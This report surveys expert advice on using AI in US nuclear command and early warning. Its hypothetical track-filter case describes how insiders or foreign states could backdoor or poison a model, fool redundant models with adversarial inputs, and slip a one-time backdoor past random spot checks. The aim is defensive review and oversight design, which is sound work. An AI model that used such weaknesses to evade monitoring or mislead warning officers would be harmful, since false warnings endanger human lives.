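Federally funded research centres are a second source of advice. Private non-profit organisations such as RAND and CNA run them, mainly for one government sponsor each, and their staff can often work with classified material. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by CNA researchers at the State Department's request, examines how AI could affect nuclear risk. CNA reports that they found some ways AI could raise the risk, some ways it could lower it, and others with a large but uncertain effect. A single tool, such as a better warning filter, can belong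 in more than one group. In a short summary, CNA (2023) recommends three nested sets of steps to promote the uses that reduce risk.

Independent institutes produce most of the public advice. They include FAS; the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the 2023 crisis exercise; and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. They can publish what they like, but they depend on grants and rarely see secret systems.

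### Five questions

American officials have no known checklist for proposals to use AI in nuclear command. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a one-day roundtable, reports that the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for this. But most advisers ask some version of these five questions:

1. Which function would the AI serve?
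2. Who could tamper with it, and how?
3. What follows if it fails?
4. What evidence supports it?
5. Who may switch it off?

In a hypothetical example of what the questions can reveal, a company offers a missile warning centre a learned model that removes false tracks from the officers' screens. The centre's sensors produce 600 false tracks a day, and an officer needs one minute to check each, so checking takes ten hours a day. The model removes 95 per cent of the false tracks, leaving 30, which take half an hour to check.

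Advisers examine whether the model only supports decisions or also makes them. The model makes the decision for any track it removes, because nobody sees that track. The company describes the model as decision support because people still decide whether a missile is coming.

An employee of the company, or someone who has broken into its computers, could plant a backdoor in the model. A foreign government could vary its missile tests to influence what the model learns, or practise attacks on a substitute model. An intruder in the centre's network could replace the model.

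The model's two possible errors have very different consequences. If it leaves a false track on the screen, an officer loses a minute, but if it removes the track of a real missile, the officers don't know about the missile until another sensor detects it. In a large attack, the ground radars would probably detect it, but several minutes later.

**Evidence.** The company tests the model on a year of recordings, which contain 219,000 false tracks and, say, 500 real launches. The model removes none of the 500. By the earlier rule of three, it might still remove up to

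3 ÷ 500 = 0.6 per cent

of real launches, or one in 167. The company has more than 400 times as much data on the error that wastes time as on the error that hides a missile. None of the 500 launches was a nuclear attack, and probably nobody was trying to fool the model with any of them.

The reviewers should also ask whether a simpler solution would work. Two or three more officers could handle ten hours of checking a day, without the risk of an opponent poisoning a model's training data. The company has a much better case if new satellites are about to raise the number of false tracks to 6,000 a day, which would take 100 hours to check.

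Spot checks would help once the model was in use. Suppose officers look at 20 of the 570 removed tracks each day, chosen at random. If a fault made the model remove one real launch every day, they would have a 3.5 per cent chance of finding it on any one day and about a two-thirds chance of finding it within a month. Spot checks can therefore expose a steady fault, but they would almost certainly miss a backdoor that an opponent uses only once.

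**Switching off.** The officer on watch needs authority to turn the model off without asking anyone. The proposal would have to say so explicitly, because STRATCOM and Space Command share responsibility for missile warning. With the model off, the officers face 25 false tracks an hour, which one person can check. But if an enemy's jamming raised that to 250, the centre would need more than four people just to check them. A centre that had cut its staff because of the model could not safely turn it off.

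A careful reviewer would probably reject the proposal as written but accept a modified one. The model could dim doubtful tracks or move them down the list instead of deleting them, and a second screen could show the unfiltered data. This would preserve most of the time savings, and the officers could still see a real missile that the model had misjudged.

### Hays's risk levels

Hays, whose work the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for, published the most detailed recent advice in January 2026. He sorts possible uses of AI into three levels of risk:

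| Risk | Possible result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophe that nobody can reverse | Launching without human authorisation; judging threats with opaque models that leave people less time; giving crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative; triggering retaliation automatically |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Rerouting communications; helping to choose targets; sorting the information that reaches command centres |
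| Low | Little direct strategic effect | Monitoring equipment; predicting repairs; simulating an enemy in training |

The hypothetical track filter fits the medium level if it only sorts tracks. If it deletes tracks and nobody watches the raw data, it comes close to the high level, which includes opaque threat assessment. Its level depends as much on how officers use its output as on what the software does.

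Some low-risk uses have the same problem. Hays puts routine monitoring of early-warning sensors at his lowest risk level, which makes sense when a false alert only sends a technician to check a radar. But an opponent who could make the monitoring software report a healthy radar as faulty just before an attack might persuade officers to ignore that radar's warning. Hays's levels, which he calls illustrative, work well for a first sorting of proposals, but a reviewer would then have to examine each proposal for ways an opponent could exploit it.

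Hays also makes six recommendations for modernising the American system:

1. Put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.
2. Build models whose reasoning commanders can understand, and let independent teams audit them.
3. Design systems that give people real choices. A screen might set out the trade-offs between several responses instead of asking for a yes or a no.
4. Harden models against adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and cyber attack.
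5. Prepare for rivals' AI, because two automated systems that react to each other could escalate a crisis in ways that neither side intended.
6. Use AI to adapt nuclear plans, and to work out after a first strike which forces and radio links survive.

To support the first point, Hays cites the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which he thinks shows what happens when automation leaves no time to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues cite the same accident as a case of people wrongly distrusting a computer. Advisers who disagree about what went wrong could make opposite recommendations for a warning centre, either slowing the machine down or training officers to trust it.

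The fourth recommendation matters most for adversarial machine learning and is the hardest to apply. Hays asks for the "highest standards" of validation but doesn't give a failure rate or a number of tests, so an official can't tell whether a model has passed.

### Three models instead of one

Hays proposes building three fully independent AI systems for nuclear command. One would run every day, and the other two would stay isolated until a serious alert, when they would cross-check its advice. He notes that Project Maven had several companies train separate models to detect objects and compared their outputs.

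The benefit depends on what happens when the models disagree. Suppose that an opponent has designed an input that always fools one model. It also fools each of the others 40 per cent of the time, about the rate at which altered digits carried over to a second network in the early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. If the system takes a majority vote, the opponent needs to fool only one of the other two, and succeeds

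1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64 per cent

of the time. If the officers see all three answers, the opponent has to fool both of the others to avoid any sign of trouble, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

Hays mentions both voting and "structured dissent", in which people see the models' disagreement. Dissent is the better choice against a deliberate attack, as long as the officers have time to deal with the disagreement. The calculation assumes that the second and third models fail independently. Their failures would not be independent if all three companies had trained on the same government recordings of missile launches, which may be the only recordings available.

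### A roundtable and a risk framework

FAS and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, held an unclassified roundtable in Washington on 27 February 2025 with 30 participants from government, think tanks, universities and foundations. The participants thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, real data existed, success was easy to measure and people could check the results.

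They also questioned the common argument that AI would give a president more time to decide. Faster analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, which would leave them no better off. Governments can also gain time in other ways, such as by changing their doctrine.

FAS drew five recommendations from the day:

- Write guidelines and metrics for judging proposals.
- Turn "human control" into specific technical requirements, training and doctrine, with the most sensitive parts of the system off limits to AI.
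- Compare each AI proposal with simpler alternatives before adopting it.
- Set up channels for discussing the subject with other nuclear powers.
- Keep training people to do the work and to think critically about what AI tells them.

The third is the most useful because officials can apply it immediately, without settling any argument about AI. In the invented proposal, it led directly to the option of hiring more officers.

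FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo by a fellow in a part-time policy programme, proposes that five bodies write the guidelines together: STRATCOM, DARPA, the agency that looks after US warheads and two Pentagon policy offices. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply them. The memo also recommends seats for DARPA and the AI office on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the committee of senior defence and energy officials that approves requirements for nuclear weapons.

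Under this framework, testers would measure how often a model makes things up, how people behave when they use it, and how well both perform under attack. The tests would include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as real ones might be. The red team would attack the model and the operators together. Few published experiments do this, although an opponent has to get past both.

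Hays recommends creating a National NC3 AI Certification Authority with legal powers. It would draw on the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, federally funded centres and independent civilians. It would set minimum standards, oversee outside testing, and require a new certificate whenever a model or its surroundings changed materially. He considers the existing arrangements "woefully inadequate" for software that can change over time.

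The memo's plan would be quicker to carry out because the offices already exist and know the systems. But STRATCOM wants AI for planning and would be judging tools it had requested. A separate authority would have less reason to approve them, but it would need people who know both nuclear operations and machine learning, and few do. A reasonable first step would be to have the existing offices write the standards and an independent team, like those that already check nuclear weapon software, do the testing.

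### How risky is AI in early warning?

None of the advisers discussed here would let AI order a launch, and few object to software that predicts when an antenna will break. They disagree about the uses in between, most clearly about early warning. The roundtable's participants counted it among the low-stakes uses, but the risk-framework memo puts it among those with "significantly higher stakes", although FAS published both documents.

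The difference is partly due to the kinds of AI being discussed. The participants were thinking of software with written rules that combines data from several command centres, and they became more worried when the conversation turned to generative AI, which produces new text or images. The memo is mainly about the failings of generative AI. A learned track filter falls between the two, because it doesn't generate text but nobody can read its rules.

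Such a filter is not low-stakes by the participants' own test, which is that AI outputs are less worrying when people have time to check them. An early-warning team has about three minutes to check, and it has no records of a real nuclear attack to compare with what it sees. For learned models, the memo's view is more convincing.

Advisers also disagree about using AI for planning. The roundtable's participants placed it among the higher-risk uses, partly because a planning model would need large amounts of reliable data about an enemy's forces and intentions. Hays recommends AI for planning within limits, and STRATCOM is already developing it. In peacetime, people have weeks to check the results, so the objection applies mainly to plans that a model draws up or changes during a crisis.

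### Measures that build confidence between rivals

Wehsener and colleagues did their 2023 study for the same State Department bureau that commissioned CNA's, and they looked for steps that rival governments could take. They doubted that a full arms control treaty on AI was possible, partly because nobody could say whether it should limit the technology or particular uses of it. They recommended confidence-building measures of four kinds:

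- promises to limit AI in certain weapons and command systems
- shared standards for testing and responsible use
- better lines of communication in a crisis
- education and exchanges of knowledge, between governments and with companies

Advisers rank many of their recommendations by how much effort they require. For testing standards, the easiest step is for an American official to state that the United States will write and follow its own standards for nuclear weapon systems. A harder step is to share those standards with allies, and perhaps with adversaries. The hardest is for many countries to agree on common standards and let inspectors verify compliance.

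The scale is practical because a government can begin alone and stop wherever its rivals stop cooperating. Most diplomacy since then has focused on the easier steps. The Biden–Xi statement on human control goes a little further because it is a commitment between two governments, but it doesn't provide for inspectors.

A few of the measures deal directly with attacks on models. One is a public promise by a government department to work with companies on detecting data poisoning. Another is for governments to acknowledge that AI systems can break and that nobody should treat them as permanently reliable. A general who had said this in public would find it easier to question a warning model in a crisis.

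The participants in the study also complained that there were too few AI red teams, and suggested that organisations share what they learn about weaknesses, as companies already do in cybersecurity. They said that less than 1 per cent of federal spending on AI went to safety research, and wanted more money for test sites, common standards and ways to avoid depending on a single source of data. Sharing between rivals is risky, because a description of a weakness also shows how to exploit it. The technical experts thought governments could agree on how to test models without revealing their secret methods. This is probably true of general procedures, but less so of test results.

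### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear forces, and the systems that control them, for anything that could lead to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. According to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), the American practice began when the administration of George H. W. Bush, at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, set up a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In 1992 the commission set out more than 50 steps to prevent such use.

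Nunn later became co-chair of NTI, which began campaigning in 2020 for a new review. Congress ordered one in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2022. In its fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*, NTI asked for an independent review with outside scientists, clear direction from the president and oversight by Congress. NTI reports in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Their findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers concluded about AI or whether they considered attacks on models.

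Such a review can cover a valid order based on a false warning, a danger that the nuclear surety standards leave out. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included the warning and attack-assessment systems in the new review, and NTI wanted the new review to address mistaken use of nuclear weapons after a false warning.

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), senior director Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. She argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also wants governments to look beyond command systems to intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, because AI in any of these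 could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

A fail-safe review is one of the better proposals for dealing with the indirect route described earlier. An ordinary certification team examines one program at a time, while a fail-safe team could follow a satellite picture from the model that labels it, through the analyst's report, to the president's briefing, and find out whether anyone along the way could notice a false label. A government can also begin a review without negotiating with anyone. NTI and its partners have held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

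The main weakness of these reviews is their timing. About 32 years passed between the two American ones, and a developer can retrain a model in days, so whatever the reviewers found about AI in 2024 is probably out of date. A review every few years could still check things that change slowly, such as who has authority to switch a model off and whether officers practise working without it. A permanent team could test the models themselves.

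NTI urges caution but also sees opportunities in new technology. In a report on commercial technology, NTI (2025) put better confidence in warnings first among those opportunities and proposed a national commission on innovation in nuclear security. The two positions are compatible if reviewers can examine new technology before the armed forces depend on it.

### What became of the advice?

Governments have mostly adopted the advice that required the least change. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review affirmed human control over nuclear use, as NSCAI had recommended the year before. China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024, but Russia has not done so. NSCAI's influence is hard to measure because it had asked Washington only to affirm an existing policy.

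The Defense Innovation Board had more effect for a time. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted its principles for the ethical use of AI, one of which required that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention the principles and advises the department to adopt "any lawful use" language instead, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The omission gives officials less reason to apply the principles, though it doesn't formally repeal them.

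The Pentagon has partly followed the advice on red teams. DARPA is building one, but for battlefield vehicles and drones. Congress has ordered a department-wide AI security policy, which covers some of what Hays and the roundtable wanted but isn't specific to nuclear command. There is no public sign of a certification authority or of new seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council.

### What limits the advisers

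Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to advisers' work. The roundtable's participants believed that early warning and signal processing already used AI, but they couldn't examine how well it performed in an unclassified meeting. Advisers with security clearances have access to more information but can publish less of their work. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied one of the field's central problems for the Pentagon in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. The title page forbids further circulation without the approval of senior defence officials, although a copy has since become public. Other such studies may exist, so an outside adviser could spend a year repeating a cleared team's work.

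Sponsors influence which questions advisers study. RAND's researchers left decoys out of their study partly because their sponsor preferred it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the FAS roundtable, and its director wrote one of the two papers participants read beforehand. FAS disclosed the funding, which doesn't make the conclusions wrong. But a sponsor that worries about AI will tend to pay for studies of its dangers, and a command that wants AI will tend to pay for studies of its benefits.

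An official board can also lose its independence or disappear. The Department of War says its merged board will replace "competing recommendations" with fast, coherent guidance. That may suit buying software, but it is a poor choice for a nuclear warning model, because a second group that disagrees with the first may be the only one to notice a weakness.

Public advisers also rely heavily on one another. Hays cites the CNA study, the 2023 crisis exercise, the FAS roundtable and RAND's workshops, and the roundtable's background paper also draws on the crisis exercise. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because warnings about the same danger in several reports may all rest on the opinions of a few dozen people who met in a handful of workshops.
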